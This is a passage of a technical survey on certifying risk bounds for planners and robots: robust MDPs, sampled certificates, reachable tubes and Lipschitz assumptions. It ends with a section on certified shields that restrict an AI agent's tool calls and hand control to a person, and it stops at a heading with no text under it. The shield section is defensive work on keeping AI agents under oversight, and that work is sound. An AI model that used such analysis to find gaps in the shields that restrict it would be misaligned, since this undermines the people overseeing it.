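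PRISM can also handle interval sets, but it uses its ordinary stopping rule, which gives no guarantee. The table compares solving times in seconds.

| Model | States | Two bounds, with a guarantee | PRISM, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| lake_swarm | 20,736 | 60 | 68 |
| frozenlake | 22,500 | 52 | 25 |
| firewire | 46,878 | 78 | 111 |
| brp | 217,155 | 88 | 40 |

Adding the guarantee no more than roughly doubled the running time, and the new program was still faster on two of the models. On other models, it handled more than a million states in under a minute. These tests measured rewards rather than the risk of a catastrophe, but the backups are the same.

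### Robust search from a start state

This algorithm updates every state in every round. *Robust Planning with (L)RTDP* (Buffet and Aberdeen, 2005) adapts real-time dynamic programming (RTDP), a heuristic search that updates only the states its simulated runs visit. The adapted version looks for the best policy under the worst model when each transition probability lies in a known interval.

A plan can cost much more under the worst model. In the earlier two-action example, action $b$ costs 10 and reaches the goal with probability 0.1, so repeating it until it succeeds costs 100 on average. If the probability could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15, the worst-case cost is 200. If the interval started at 0, the agent would never reach the goal under the worst model, and the cost would be infinite. Robust RTDP therefore needs the goal to remain reachable from every state it visits, which a planner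 can check in advance by analysing the graph.

RTDP keeps only one value function, so it doesn't provide the upper bound that a certificate needs. Bounded RTDP could provide one by using the worst-case backup for both of its bounds. If this backup doesn't raise the upper bound in any state, then by Hansen's argument, the policy that is greedy with respect to the upper bound has a cost no higher than that bound under every model in the set. For risk, unexplored states would keep their upper bound of 1.

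### From observations to a model set

The engineer can build a model set from data. Suppose she has observed an action $n$ times in some state, and the action has $k$ possible next states. A standard inequality says that the observed frequencies are within an L1 distance of

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\ln\frac{2^k - 2}{\delta}}$$

of the true probabilities, with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$. This is the L1 confidence radius. For a step that ends either in a fall or safely, $k$ is 2, and a radius of 0.04 at 95% confidence requires 4,611 observations. Halving the radius takes four times as many.

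A policy passes through many states, and the set has to contain the true probabilities in all of them. The simplest way to ensure this is to divide the permitted error $\delta$ among all pairs of states and actions. If each of 20 steps has its own unknown probability of a fall, each step gets an error of 0.25%, and the engineer needs 8,356 observations per step for the same radius. With a million pairs, she would need about 21,900 observations of each. The number per pair grows slowly, but she has to collect data on every pair, including those that robots seldom visit.

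The radius is also much too wide for rare events. With a general inequality of this kind, the engineer would need about 228,000 steps without a fall to show that the chance of a fall is below 0.00256 per step. With a calculation designed for this case, the engineer would need far fewer steps.

### How many steps the ledge test needs

To keep the risk of a 20-step walk within 5%, the chance of a fall must be at most $1 - 0.95^{1/20} = 0.00256$ per step. If the true chance were higher, the probability that a robot completes $n$ steps without falling would be below $0.99744^n$, which drops below 5% at $n = 1{,}169$. So 1,169 steps without a fall certify the walk at 95% confidence, assuming every step is equally dangerous and falls are independent.

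A good robot will usually fail this test. If its true chance of a fall is 0.001 per step, its risk on the walk is only 2%, but it completes 1,169 steps without falling just 31% of the time. The engineer can improve its chances by planning a longer test that allows some falls. A test of 1,851 steps that allows one fall gives the same confidence, and the robot passes 45% of the time. With about 4,100 steps and five falls allowed, it passes about 77% of the time, but the engineer should expect to lose four robots.

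The tester must fix the length of the test and the number of falls allowed in advance. If she restarts the test after every failure, a robot whose chance of falling is right at the limit has a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts.

She can also test complete walks, which removes the need to assume that all steps are equally dangerous. This takes 59 walks without a fall, or 1,180 steps, because $0.95^{59}$ is just below 5%. Certifying each of the 20 steps separately to the same limit would take 2,337 safe attempts at each, or 46,740 in total. But the 59 walks certify only the policy the robot followed, while a planner can use the separate limits as a model set to assess any policy on that ledge.

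### Confidence in the data and risk in execution

The test's 95% confidence refers to the data, and means that a ledge whose risk exceeds 5% has less than a 5% chance of passing. A later walk on a ledge that meets the limit has at most a 5% risk.

The confidence is not the probability that a ledge that passes the test is safe enough. Suppose an engineer tests 100 ledges. On 90 of them, the chance of a fall is 0.003 per step, which gives a total risk of 5.8% and exceeds the budget. On the other 10, the chance is 0.001 per step, which is within the budget. On average, about 2.7 of the ledges over the budget and 3.1 of those within it pass, so nearly half of the ledges that pass are over the budget, even though the test works as designed.

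An operator can add the two percentages before anyone collects the data. The model set misses the true environment with probability at most $\delta$, and the risk could then be as high as 100%. Otherwise, any plan she approves has a risk of at most $\Delta$. The probability that she approves a plan and the robot then falls is therefore at most $\delta + \Delta$, or 10% in this case. For a total of 5%, she could require 99% confidence and a risk of at most 4%, which takes 2,257 steps without a fall.

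The percentages also apply differently when robots repeat the plan. Each walk carries a new risk of a fall, but the same data error affects every robot that relies on the certificate. If a company sends 1,000 robots along ledges with a certificate based on one unlucky data set, the certificate is wrong for all 1,000.

### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking estimates the probability of an event from simulated runs and reports how confident the user can be in the result. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) combines this method with upper and lower bounds for an unlimited horizon. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that the true value lies between the bounds with a probability the user chooses.

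Their program counts how often each action leads to each next state. It subtracts a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta_T)/(2n)}$ from each observed frequency to get a lower limit on the transition's probability, where $\delta_T$ is the share of the permitted error allotted to that transition. The lower limits add up to less than 1. The program computes the upper bound by assigning all the remaining probability to the target, and the lower bound by assigning none of it to the target.

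In the paper's example, an action leads to the target or to a dead end with probability 0.5 each. If five samples reach the target once and the dead end four times, the margin is 0.48 with $\delta_T = 0.1$, so the program can assume only that the dead end has a probability of at least 0.32. This lowers the upper bound on the probability of reaching the target from 1 to 0.68. After 500 samples, the bounds are about 0.45 and 0.55. The 2014 sampling algorithm of Brázdil and colleagues would need over a billion steps before it could update anything in this example.

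The program alternates between sampling and computing bounds. Checking the data repeatedly would normally increase the chance of an error, so the program allows an error probability of $\delta/2$ in the first round, $\delta/4$ in the second and so on. These probabilities never add up to more than $\delta$, so the user can stop after any round.

The program needs a separate test for loops, because a run that keeps returning to the same states may be in an end component or may just not have taken an exit yet. The test requires a lower bound $p_{\min}$ on the positive transition probabilities. If an exit exists, each attempt takes it with probability at least $p_{\min}$, so the probability of missing it $n$ times in a row is at most $(1 - p_{\min})^n$. Once this bound is small enough, the program treats the loop as closed.

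Ashok and colleagues ran 16 test problems for 30 minutes each. When the program was given only $p_{\min}$, the gap between the bounds fell below 0.1 on 6 problems and stayed at 1 on 5. They then also gave it the number of next states for each action. This lets the program detect when it has seen every next state, and then assign the remaining probability to the worst of these states instead of to the target. The gap then fell below 0.01 on 15 of the 16 problems. On a wireless network model, it shrank from 0.87 to 0.

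### Transitions too rare to observe

*Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) shows why sampling needs a number like $p_{\min}$. The paper studies whether samples can prove that a given policy reaches a target with probability 1. Its certificate is a ranking supermartingale, a function that is never negative and falls on average by at least a fixed positive amount at every step outside the target. The function can't keep falling forever, so the agent reaches the target with probability 1. The expected number of remaining steps is such a function, since it falls by an average of exactly 1 per step.

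No algorithm can learn such a certificate, or check a proposed one, with a number of samples that depends only on the number of states, the number of actions and the required confidence. The proof uses a state from which the agent moves to the target with a tiny probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise stays put. Until the algorithm has seen the agent leave, its data look the same as data from a state that the agent can never leave, where no certificate exists. At 95% confidence, the algorithm needs about 3,000 samples if $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and about 3 million if $\varepsilon$ is one in a million. Since $\varepsilon$ can be even smaller, no fixed number of samples is always enough.

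The same obstacle prevents safe steps alone from proving that a robot will never fall, and knowing $p_{\min}$ removes it here too. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, a robot that can fall will do so within 2,995 steps with 95% probability, so 2,995 safe steps show with 95% confidence that the robot can't fall.

This conclusion depends entirely on $p_{\min}$. If the true chance of a fall is 0.0001, the robot has a 74% chance of completing the 2,995 steps safely, in which case the engineer would wrongly certify that it can never fall. Akshay and colleagues call the assumption mild, and Ashok and colleagues note that it is realistic for chemical reactions with known rates and for models whose probabilities appear in a written description. The assumption seems much less mild for physical catastrophes, which are the events most likely to be rarer than anyone assumed.

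When $p_{\min}$ is known, Akshay and colleagues learn a model from samples and use it to compute the expected number of steps to the target from each state. These values serve as the certificate, because in the model they fall by 1 on average at each step. Let $B$ be the largest value and $\eta$ the sum of the model's errors over all transitions. The errors can raise the average value of the next state by at most $B\eta$, so the certificate also holds in the true environment if $B\eta < 1$. This can require an extremely accurate model. If $p_{\min}$ is 0.1 and the target is up to five transitions away, the paper's formula requires $\eta$ to be below about $6 \times 10^{-8}$.

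In tests on seven small models, the certificate was always valid, but the condition $B\eta < 1$ failed in three. In the most extreme case, a model with 100 states, $B$ was 10,667 and $\eta$ was 0.01, so $B\eta$ was over 100 times the limit. The condition is too strict because it multiplies the total error by the largest value anywhere. A worst-case backup in each state would use only that state's error and the values of its next states, so it should accept more of the valid certificates. The tests don't measure how well learning from samples works, because the researchers created each "true" environment by slightly changing a known model.

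### Certificates for an agent that is still learning

A learning agent changes its policy as it gathers data, so an earlier certificate may not apply to its current policy. In *Policy Certificates*, Dann, Li and colleagues (2019) have the agent issue a new certificate before each episode, a single run of fixed length. The certificate gives an interval for the policy's expected total reward and a limit on how far that reward falls below the best policy's. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, all the certificates are correct. A doctor could step in, for example, if the certificate for the next patient is too weak.

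The interval covers the expected reward, not the reward from the next episode. An engineer can still use it to bound risk by giving the agent a reward of 1 for finishing an episode without entering an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is then 1 minus the risk, so a lower limit of 0.95 certifies a risk of at most 5%. Dann and colleagues suggest certificates for other properties, such as conditional value at risk, as future work.

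The agent chooses its policy using the same data it uses to estimate the probabilities, so a confidence interval designed for a fixed policy may be wrong. An L1 set avoids this problem because it covers every policy at once, but its radius grows with the square root of the number of states. Dann and colleagues obtain narrower intervals by applying the statistical inequality to the best policy, which doesn't depend on the data. They can do this because their algorithm's policy gets steadily closer to the best one, and the difference between the upper and lower bounds limits how far apart the two policies' values can be.

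The certificates inform the operator but don't restrict the agent. The algorithm chooses the policy with the highest upper bound, which encourages it to try actions it knows little about. To use the certificates as a safety check, the operator would have to block every episode whose lower bound is too low, and the agent might then never gather the data it needs to raise that bound. She could get that data from a simulator or from a policy she has already certified.

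In one experiment, an agent performed a simulated task with 10 states, 40 actions and 5 steps per episode. Its rewards depended on ten background numbers, which it saw before each episode. After 2 million episodes, the researchers changed the distribution of these numbers. The policy's shortfall and the certificates' limit on it both rose sharply. The correlation between the two over the experiment was 0.94.

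The certificates changed because the agent could observe that the new cases differed from the old ones. A change the robot cannot detect, such as ice it has no sensor for, would leave the intervals as narrow as before, because every method that builds a model set from data assumes that the robot acts in the environment that produced the data.

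## Certifying a fixed action sequence with continuous dynamics

The model sets of the previous section come from counting how often each action leads to each next state. Counting fails for a robot whose position and speed vary continuously, because it almost never visits exactly the same state twice. The engineer instead has to use measurements at some states to draw conclusions about nearby ones.

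Many learned robot controllers output a block of actions at once, perhaps 20 steps long, so a certifier has to accept or reject the whole block before the robot starts it.

### Reachable tubes

A reachable tube is a sequence of sets, called slices, one per time step, meant to contain every state the system could be in. The certifier starts with the set of possible initial states. At each step, it applies the model to every state in the set, then widens the result by a bound on the model's error. It accepts the action sequence only if no slice contains an unsafe state. If the error bound is correct, the system can't be in an unsafe state at the end of any step.

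Suppose a robot walks along the middle of a ledge whose edges are 1 metre to either side. The model predicts that it stays exactly in the middle, but each step may push it up to 0.1 metres sideways. If the ledge also multiplies any existing deviation by a factor $a$ at each step, the half-width $w_t$ of the tube grows according to

$$w_{t+1} = a\,w_t + 0.1, \qquad w_0 = 0.$$

An off-centre robot drifts further out on a humped ledge (say, $a = 1.2$) and slides back towards the middle on a hollow one (say, $a = 0.8$). The table gives the half-width in metres.

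| Steps | Humped, $a = 1.2$ | Flat, $a = 1$ | Hollow, $a = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 2.60 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 18.67 | 2.00 | 0.49 |

The error per step is the same on all three ledges, but the certifier can approve at most six steps on the humped ledge and nine on the flat one. On the hollow ledge, it can approve a walk of any length because the half-width never exceeds 0.5 metres.

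A slice covers only the end of a step. A car at 25 metres per second moves 2.5 metres in a tenth of a second, so it could pass through a thin obstacle without any slice touching it. The engineer can prevent this by using shorter steps or enlarging the obstacles.

### Two environments that fit the same data

The certifier needs a basis for the limit of 0.1 metres per step. *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines what a certifier can conclude from a model, such as a simulator, and only a few observations of the true environment. Each observation gives a state, an action and the state that followed, measured to within a known error. The true environment is deterministic, so the certifier is uncertain only about the model error and the starting state.

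Suppose the engineer has measured the robot's sideways drift all along the ledge except around the tenth step, where a loose slab lies. The slab might push the robot to the left or equally far to the right, and both possibilities fit the data.

The proof makes this precise. Let $z$ stand for a state together with an action, and let $r_0(z)$ be any smooth model error that fits the data. The proof picks a point on the planned path with no observations close by, and a smooth function $\phi$ that equals 1 at that point and 0 outside a small region around it. It then defines two environments with model errors

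$$r^{+}(z) = r_0(z) + a\,\phi(z) \qquad \text{and} \qquad r^{-}(z) = r_0(z) - a\,\phi(z),$$

where $a$ is now the size of the push. The two environments agree wherever there are data, so a deterministic certifier receives the same input for both and returns the same tube. The robot follows the same path in both until it reaches the chosen point, and one step later its two possible positions are $2a$ apart. A tube that contains both must have a half-width of at least $a$. Since the data put no limit on $a$, no finite tube is wide enough.

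A certifier therefore can't have all three of the following properties when the plan passes through a region without data:

- It is sound for every environment that fits the data.
- It returns a tube of finite width.
- It assumes nothing about the model error away from the observations.

A certifier that gives up finite tubes has to decline to certify the plan or return an unbounded tube, which is useless. If it gives up soundness, its tubes may miss the robot's true path. To keep both, it has to assume something that the data can't confirm.

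One might object that no slab can throw a robot a kilometre. That is true, but a limit on the size of the push is already an assumption beyond the data. Huang and colleagues prove a second result for this case, where the engineer knows limits on the size of the model error and on how sharply it can vary. The half-width $w_T$ at the end of the plan must then satisfy

$$w_T \;\ge\; a\,g - C a^2,$$

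for every push $a$ that is small enough to respect those limits. Here $g$ is the factor by which the remaining steps magnify a small displacement, and $C$ allows for the curvature of the dynamics. If the dynamics are linear, $C$ is zero. A push of 0.1 metres on the tenth of 20 steps then requires a final half-width of at least $0.1 \times 1.2^{10} = 0.62$ metres on the humped ledge, but only 0.01 metres on the hollow one.

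More data near the path reduce this minimum, because a push confined to a narrower gap has to rise and fall more sharply. Halving the gap can reduce the largest permitted push to a quarter of its size. Huang and colleagues computed the minimum for 64 combinations of time step and state variable for a simulated car. All 64 values were positive, but the largest was only about 0.04 metres, so the second result alone would rarely rule out a useful certificate for this car.

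### A limit on how fast the model error can vary

The method that Huang and colleagues propose, ForeReach, keeps soundness and finite tubes by assuming a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how much a quantity can change per unit of distance. The user supplies a number $L_{k\ell}$ for each component $k$ of the model error and each state or action variable $\ell$, such that

$$|r_k(z) - r_k(z')| \;\le\; \sum_{\ell} L_{k\ell}\,|z_\ell - z'_\ell|$$

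for any two points $z$ and $z'$ in a region called the certification domain. Every observation then limits the model error at all other points in the domain.

Suppose the sideways drift can change by at most 0.05 metres per metre of ledge, and each measurement is accurate to 0.01 metres. The engineer measures a drift of 0.02 at the start and 0.11 two metres further on. At the one-metre mark, the first measurement allows a drift between −0.04 and 0.08, and the second allows one between 0.05 and 0.17. Both must hold, so the drift there is between 0.05 and 0.08. At the 12-metre mark, ten metres past the last measurement, the same calculation gives a range from −0.40 to 0.62, which is 34 times as wide.

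The measurements can also contradict the bound. If the second drift had been 0.15, the two values would have differed by 0.13, but the bound and the measurement errors together allow only $0.05 \times 2 + 2 \times 0.01 = 0.12$. Either the Lipschitz bound or the stated accuracy would have to be wrong.

ForeReach works as follows:

1. Compare every pair of observations, and decline if any pair contradicts the Lipschitz bound.
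2. Combine the current slice with the next planned action. Decline if the smallest box around the result extends outside the certification domain, or if the program can't find a finite limit on how far the model departs from a straight-line approximation there.
3. Move the slice through that approximation, and widen it by the approximation's error and by the range of model errors that the observations allow.
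4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to the end of the plan. Issue a certificate if every slice is clear of the unsafe states, and otherwise decline.

The program reports which check failed, which is useful because the remedies differ. If the plan leaves the domain, it needs a Lipschitz bound for a larger region. If a slice touches an obstacle, more data nearby or a path farther from the obstacle may be enough.

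The slices are zonotopes, which a program stores as a centre and a list of vectors. A zonotope contains every point that equals the centre plus the sum of the vectors, each multiplied by some number between −1 and 1. Boxes are simpler, but they include more points outside the true set. If a system rotates by 45 degrees at each step and the program draws a new box around the result, the box's sides grow by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ per step, or 32 in ten steps, although the true set keeps its size. In the car experiments, zonotopes covered 24% to 58% less area than boxes.

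The guarantee depends on the Lipschitz bound, which has to come from outside the data. An engineer might derive it from the equations of motion and known ranges for the physical parameters. She can't get it by measuring slopes between observations, because the error may change faster where she has no observations.

### How ForeReach performed

The main test used a simulated car with six state variables. In the model, the tyres always grip, but in the true environment they lose grip in hard turns. The observations included hard turns in one direction only. "Supported" plans turned in that direction, and "unsupported" plans turned the other way. Each plan lasted 12 steps of 0.1 seconds.

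ForeReach certified 0.490 of the truly safe supported plans with 25 observations and 0.983 with 400. With 400 observations, it certified none of the unsupported plans. About 95% of them left the certification domain, and the tubes for the rest came too close to an obstacle. Every tube it completed for an unsupported plan contained the car's true path, but with 400 observations it completed tubes for only about 5% of these plans.

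A simple calibration method, compared with ForeReach, uses all the observations to set one limit on the model error everywhere. The share of unsupported plans whose true path stayed inside this method's tube fell from 0.422 with 25 observations to 0.045 with 400. The extra observations made the method worse because they all came from the supported region, where a tighter limit was safe. Tests on supported plans alone would not have revealed the problem, since the method certified 0.980 of the safe ones.

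The table compares ForeReach with six other methods at 400 observations. One is Gaussian process regression, which attaches an error bar to each prediction, and another is an earlier Lipschitz-based method by Alanwar and colleagues.

| Method | Unsupported plans: share of completed tubes that contain the true path | Supported plans: share of safe plans certified |
|---|---|---|
| ForeReach | 1.000 | 0.983 |
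| One error limit for all regions | 0.045 | 0.980 |
| One error limit per region | 0.902 | 0.070 |
| Error limit from a fitted normal distribution | 0.174 | 1.000 |
| Gaussian process, 2 standard deviations | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Gaussian process, 3 standard deviations | 0.102 | 1.000 |
| Earlier Lipschitz-based method | 1.000 | 0.000 |

In a simpler test with a moving point, the single error limit led to a certificate for every unsupported plan. None of the tubes contained the true path, and half of the certified plans entered the unsafe set.

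The placement of the data mattered more than the amount. A learned policy produced 20-step action blocks for the car, and ForeReach certified 69.5% of the safe ones when it had 400 observations spread over a fixed grid. ForeReach certified 82.6% with only 100 observations placed where the policy tends to drive, and 97.1% with 400 placed there. It declined to certify about 5% of the blocks in the quarter closest to the data and 96% of those in the quarter furthest away.

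These results come from favourable conditions. The true environment was a simulation whose equations the researchers knew, so they could check that their Lipschitz bound was valid. In another test, where the model's parameters matched the true ones, they computed the bound using only ranges for the physical parameters. ForeReach then certified 99.3% of the safe supported plans when the ranges were ±5% and 87.0% when they were ±20%. The car's model also had to be very accurate, since making it 1.4% worse reduced the share of safe plans certified to one half.

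### When the Lipschitz bound is too small

Huang and colleagues also gave ForeReach a Lipschitz bound that was about 32 times too small. The model error in this test was almost constant at low speeds and rose steeply above a certain speed, but all the observations came from low speeds. No pair of observations contradicted the bound, so the program continued. The tube was too narrow, and ForeReach falsely certified an action sequence whose true path hit the obstacle.

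With measurement noise, ForeReach declined the same plan, but only because its allowance for noise happened to widen the tube enough to touch the obstacle. The comparison of observations still detected no error. When the researchers halved the bound again, the comparison detected the error in 9 of 140 conditions. Three published methods for estimating a Lipschitz bound from data would not have helped, because each returned a slope of zero.

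Passing a consistency check is therefore weak evidence for the bound. The engineer should ask where the bound came from and whether its derivation covers the speeds and positions the plan will reach.

### Guarantees without a Lipschitz bound

Statistical methods can avoid the Lipschitz assumption, but they need one about where the data come from. The most common approach is conformal calibration. Suppose an engineer has recorded the prediction error on 19 runs, and the next run is of the same kind. Its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so it exceeds all the recorded ones with probability at most 5%. She can use the largest recorded error as her limit without knowing the shape of the error distribution.

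The argument fails if the next run differs systematically from the earlier ones, for example if the earlier runs were left turns and the next is a right turn. It can also fail when a planner chooses the plan by its predicted safety, because this favours plans whose risk the model underestimates.

A version by Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou adjusts for such differences by giving more weight to nearby observations and adding an allowance for how much the errors may have changed. Huang and colleagues applied its formulas to their car plans with a permitted error probability of 10%. Spread over 12 steps, this leaves 0.83% per step, which requires the equivalent of at least 119 relevant observations. With 100 or fewer observations, the error limit was infinite. With 200, it was finite, but the allowances raised the total permitted error probability to about 31, which is meaningless because a probability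 can't exceed 1. The comparison left out the original method's joint optimisation of plan and feedback and its use of new data during the run, so it doesn't test that method at its best.

In *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025) make a weaker claim that needs neither a model nor a Lipschitz bound. Their method fits a barrier certificate, a function that is negative outside the safe region and at least zero inside it. If no step from inside the region can make the function negative, the system never leaves. The method can test this only on samples, so the result is statistical. With high confidence, for most states in the region, the system is likely to remain there for one more step.

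For a certificate with ten adjustable coefficients, the paper's sample-size formula requires about 2,600 samples to show, with 95% confidence, that at least 90% of states have at least a 90% chance of a safe next step. Wu and colleagues propose reapplying the guarantee at every step while the system runs, but they acknowledge that this doesn't make every trajectory safe. The remaining 10% of states could include a crumbling corner that every robot has to cross.

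### What feedback adds

A robot that measures its position can correct its course. Suppose that on the humped ledge it steers back by 0.4 metres for every metre of deviation. The factor of 1.2 then becomes 0.8, and the half-width of the tube never exceeds 0.5 metres. With a fixed action sequence, the same robot could be over the edge after seven steps.

The correction has to be accurate enough and strong enough. If the position sensor is off by up to 0.05 metres, steering adds another 0.02 metres of error per step, which raises the limit to 0.6 metres. If the robot can move back by at most 0.1 metres per step, the worst-case deviation keeps growing and passes the edge on step 11.

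Feedback prevents later steps from magnifying an error. After a push of 0.1 metres on the tenth of 20 steps, it reduces the displacement at the end from 0.62 metres to 0.01. Certification still requires an assumption about the model error, because if an unmeasured slab could push the robot any distance in one step, the robot might be over the edge before it could react.

A robot that executes action blocks gets part of this benefit by measuring its position between blocks. On the humped ledge, it could walk in certified blocks of six steps if the first action of each block could bring it back to the middle. It would also need a backup policy in case it could not find an acceptable block.

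Tracking-error margins use feedback to simplify planning. In FaSTrack, introduced by Herbert, Chen and colleagues in 2017, the planner searches a simple model, such as a point that can move in any direction, and a controller makes the real vehicle follow the planned path. Before planning begins, a program uses a more detailed model to compute how far the vehicle can get from its planned position. It models the problem as a game in which the controller minimizes this distance while the planner and outside disturbances, such as wind, maximize it. The planner then enlarges every obstacle by the resulting margin.

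For the steered robot on the humped ledge, the margin would be 0.5 metres. It holds for every path the simple model can produce, so the planner can compare thousands of paths without weakening the guarantee. The guarantee depends on the detailed model and its limit on disturbances. If a gust exceeds that limit, the vehicle may stray outside the margin even though the path was clear. Solving the game also takes a lot of computation and memory for vehicles with many state variables, because the standard method stores a value for every cell of a grid.

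### Safety bounds for learned dynamics

The detailed model may itself be learned from data. *Probabilistic reach-avoid for Bayesian neural networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2024) uses a Bayesian neural network as the model. Such a network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single set of values, so its predictions are more spread out where the data leave more doubt. For a policy with feedback, the paper's method computes a lower bound on the probability of reaching a goal within a given number of steps without first entering an unsafe state. One minus this bound is an upper bound on the probability that the robot enters an unsafe state before reaching the goal within those steps.

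The program divides the state space into cells and works backwards from the goal, whose cells have the value 1. For every other cell, it samples sets of network weights and widens each into a small box. It calculates a range that contains the network's prediction for every state in the cell and every set of weights in the box. If that range, widened to allow for noise, lies entirely in cells with at least a certain value, the program counts the probability of that box of weights towards the bound; it treats anything it can't verify as failure.

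In the experiments, a simulated puck had to go around obstacles to reach a goal. The bounds are averages over all states, while the simulated runs begin at the start state.

| Obstacle layout | Learned policy: average bound | Learned policy: successful runs | Policy chosen to maximise the bound: average bound | Same policy: successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One obstacle | 0.212 | 0.789 | 0.789 | 0.94 |
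| Three obstacles | 0.192 | 0.805 | 0.597 | 0.94 |
| Zigzag | 0.189 | 0.815 | 0.710 | 1.00 |

Choosing actions for their certified safety made the policy easier to certify and more successful. Certification took about 6 hours on 90 processor cores for a state with four variables and a horizon of 50 steps. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. The bounds are weak partly because the computation was unfinished. With a three-layer network, for example, the average bound rose from 0.621 to 0.867 when the program used more samples.

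These bounds assume that the network's distribution over weights describes the true environment. Wicker and colleagues state that their results hold only for the distribution the training method produces. On the one-obstacle layout, a faster training method known to understate uncertainty gave the learned policy an average bound of 0.399, compared with 0.212 for a more careful method. An operator who looked only at the bounds would prefer the less reliable model.

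The calculation also draws new network weights at every step, which can hide a persistent error. Suppose the network assigns equal probability to two possibilities: a flat ledge always pushes the robot 0.1 metres left per step, or it always pushes it 0.1 metres right. Either way, a robot that never corrects its course will reach an edge in ten steps. But if the direction is drawn again at each step, the pushes mostly cancel, and the calculated probability of reaching an edge in those ten steps is only $2 \times 0.5^{10}$, or 0.2%.

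### Anytime bounds over infinitely many states

Dividing the state space into cells spends as much effort on states that the robot will almost never reach as on those along its path. Grover, Křetínský and colleagues (2020), in *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes*, avoid this by extending the adapted Bounded RTDP algorithm of Brázdil and colleagues to continuous states and actions. Their algorithm stores upper and lower bounds only at the states and actions it has sampled, and it uses a Lipschitz bound to extend them to the rest. If $\hat U(s')$ is the stored upper bound at a sampled state $s'$, $d(s,s')$ the distance to another state $s$, and $C$ the Lipschitz bound, the upper bound at $s$ is

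$$U(s) = \min_{s'} \big(\hat U(s') + C\, d(s,s')\big).$$

For example, if the risk at one point is at most 2% and can change by at most 50 percentage points per metre, the risk 10 centimetres away is at most 7%. Each time the algorithm samples a state and an action, it backs up both bounds for that pair.

The Lipschitz bound here limits how fast the probability of reaching the target changes, whereas in ForeReach it limits the model error, but it is needed for a similar reason. Grover and colleagues describe a system in which the probability of success oscillates and every sampled state happens to lie at a peak. Without a known limit on the slope, the algorithm can't rule out much lower values between those states.

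Cliffs are difficult for this method. If a robot 1 centimetre from the edge can still walk away with a 10% risk, the risk rises by 90 percentage points over that centimetre. A Lipschitz constant large enough to allow this makes a stored bound useless for states more than about a centimetre away. The engineer can fix this by dividing the state space along the edge and using only samples from the same side, but has to know exactly where the edge is.

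The upper bound is guaranteed to converge to the true value only if every policy eventually reaches either the target or a region from which the target is unreachable. A robot that can wait forever violates this condition. The bounds are still correct, but the upper bound may stay too high to be useful, as it does with end components in finite models.

These bounds describe the risk in the model, so the engineer still has to add an allowance for model error.

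## Safety certificates for AI agents

An agent built on a language model repeatedly calls a software tool, reads the result and chooses the next call, until it finishes its task or gives up. Some calls, such as deleting a database or sending a payment, are irreversible. Engineers can't write equations for how the agent will choose its calls, and they may replace its language model within a few months, which would make a certificate for the old one useless.

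*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) certifies a shield between the agent and its tools. If the certificate holds, every agent behind the shield stays within the same risk budget, whichever language model chooses the tool calls. The shield's fallback is to stop and hand over to a person, whereas recovery-based shields need a backup policy that brings the system to safety.

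### From a transcript to a few facts

The agent may base its next tool call on its whole transcript, which contains every instruction, call and reply so far. The engineer replaces the transcript with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent can write to files, whether it is in a protected folder and whether it has made an irreversible call. Four such facts give at most 16 states. She also sorts the tool calls into a fixed number of types. One type, HALT, ends the task and returns control to a person.

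Baheri and Wei make four assumptions about the resulting model:

- Given the current facts and the next call, the rest of the transcript doesn't affect the probabilities of the next facts. This is the Markov assumption.
- Harm is permanent, so the system never leaves an unsafe state.
- HALT is safe in every state where harm has not already occurred.
- A call has the same outcome probabilities whichever agent makes it.

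The model is then a Markov decision process, and the shield is a list $D(s)$ of the calls permitted in each state $s$. The planner doesn't know which agent will run, so it computes the risk for the worst one. Write $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ for the set of distributions that the data allow for call $a$ in state $s$. The highest risk over the next $k$ calls is at most

$$\bar V_k(s) = \max_{a \in D(s)} \; \max_{q \,\in\, \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \; \sum_{s'} q(s')\, \bar V_{k-1}(s'),$$

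where $\bar V$ is always 1 in unsafe states and 0 after HALT, and $\bar V_0$ is 0 in all other states. The first maximum selects the most dangerous permitted call, and the second selects the most dangerous distribution. An agent that remembers the whole transcript or chooses at random can't do more damage than this, because the Markov assumption makes the extra information useless to it.

If a permitted call causes harm with a probability of up to 0.5%, the worst agent repeats it. Over ten calls, the risk is then up to $1 - 0.995^{10} \approx 4.9\%$, even if a sensible agent would make that call only once.

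### Building the model set from logs

The sets $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ come from logs of earlier tasks. The planner puts the L1 confidence radius around the observed frequencies, but the usual formula assumes a number of observations fixed in advance. In agent logs, this number depends on the outcomes. Suppose a tool fails on 10% of calls, and each agent stops using it after its first failure. Each agent's log contains exactly one failure, and the failure rates in these logs average about 26%. If the agents instead retried until their first success, the logs would make the tool look too reliable.

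Baheri and Wei avoid this bias by having the engineer decide, before she sees the logs, how many observations to use for each state and call. The program uses exactly that many, in the order they occurred, and discards the rest. If the logs contain too few, it treats the call as unobserved in that state.

For an unobserved call, the engineer has to list the possible outcomes, and the model set contains every distribution over them. If one of these outcomes is harmful, the worst distribution makes harm certain, so the shield will usually forbid the call. If none can lead to harm, the agent may make the call even though nobody has tried it. The logs therefore only have to cover normal operation, and no one needs to cause an accident to collect data.

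A shield that permits only HALT always passes, with a risk of zero. To find a more useful one, the program starts by permitting every call in every state, then forbids one call in one state at a time until the certificate meets the budget. It gives priority to changes that reduce the risk a lot, hinder a competent agent little, and keep the goal reachable. The result may not be the least restrictive shield. The engineer can use the same logs to choose the shield and certify it, because the confidence sets cover every shield at once.

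### How the shield performed

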